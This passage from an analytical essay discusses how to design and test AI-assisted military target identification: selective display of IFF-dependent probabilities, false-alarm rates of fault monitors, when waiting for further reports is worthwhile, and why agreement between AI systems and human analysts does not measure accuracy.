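One way to limit the load is to show only what could change the decision. The aircraft in the first identification example was 80% likely to be hostile, but only 30% without the IFF evidence. A display could show this as "80% hostile, 30% if IFF is down". The operator would then know which equipment to check, and could skip the details of tracks whose label would stay the same if any one source were lost.

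Warnings have to be selective too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tracks contain a fault, and a monitor flags 18 of them but also 10% of the fault-free tracks. Only 16% of its 116 flags are real. Crews will learn to dismiss them, much as commanders dismissed the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of fault-free tracks, about 65% of its flags would be real.

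More feeds can also stall a decision, because there is always another to wait for. A commander can avoid some of this delay by asking whether the next report could change the decision. If the aircraft is 80% likely to be hostile and the commander would fire at anything above 60%, a contrary report with a likelihood ratio of 2 would lower the probability only to 67%, so there is no point in waiting for it. A valid IFF reply would reverse the decision, so a second query is worth a few seconds if the commander has them.

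The same trial can test whether these additions help by including the annotated fused display as a third option. Suppose the annotations raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to 65% when there is a fault, but distract crews and lower it from 90% to 87% when inputs are sound. If all errors are equally harmful, the annotated display beats the plain one only when more than one decision in six involves a fault. If errors under a fault are five times as harmful, it is better when more than about 4% of decisions involve one. The case for adding annotations therefore depends largely on how harmful the rare errors under a fault are.

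### Why agreement with analysts does not measure accuracy

Comparing a system's answers with those of human analysts is cheaper than running a full trial. The U.S. Army reportedly aims for 90 to 95% agreement between AI and analysts, but agreement doesn't measure how often either is right.

If analysts identify 80 of 100 objects correctly and an AI agrees with them on 95, the AI could be right about anywhere from 75 to 85 objects, depending on who was right in the five disagreements. A perfect AI would agree with the analysts only on the 80 objects they got right, so it would fail a 90% agreement target that the less accurate AI passed.

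The target of 95% agreement with analysts is therefore informative only if someone has measured the analysts' accuracy separately. Two sets of answers that agree 95% of the time cannot differ in accuracy by more than five percentage points.

Observers can also agree often without any skill. If 95% of the vehicles in an area are civilian, two observers who each label 5% of vehicles "military" at random will agree about 90.5% of the time. A better test would report agreement separately for the vehicles that really are military, where both observers would almost always be wrong.

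Agreement between the AI and the analysts is least informative when both rely on the same evidence, such as the outdated Minab record. An AI trained on analysts' past labels may have learned their habitual mistakes.

Analysts in a test should also record their own answers before they see the machine's. Otherwise, a rise in automation bias would look like progress towards the target. In the aircraft experiments, every participant who switched to match the AI's advice raised the rate of agreement, whether the advice was right or wrong.

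To measure accuracy, testers need objects whose identity they know from another source, such as vehicles placed for an exercise or sites an inspector has visited. When they cannot establish the truth for every object, they should start with the cases where the AI and the analysts disagree. At 95% agreement, there are 50 of these in 1,000. They also need to check a random sample of the other 950, because any errors the AI and the analysts share would be among them.
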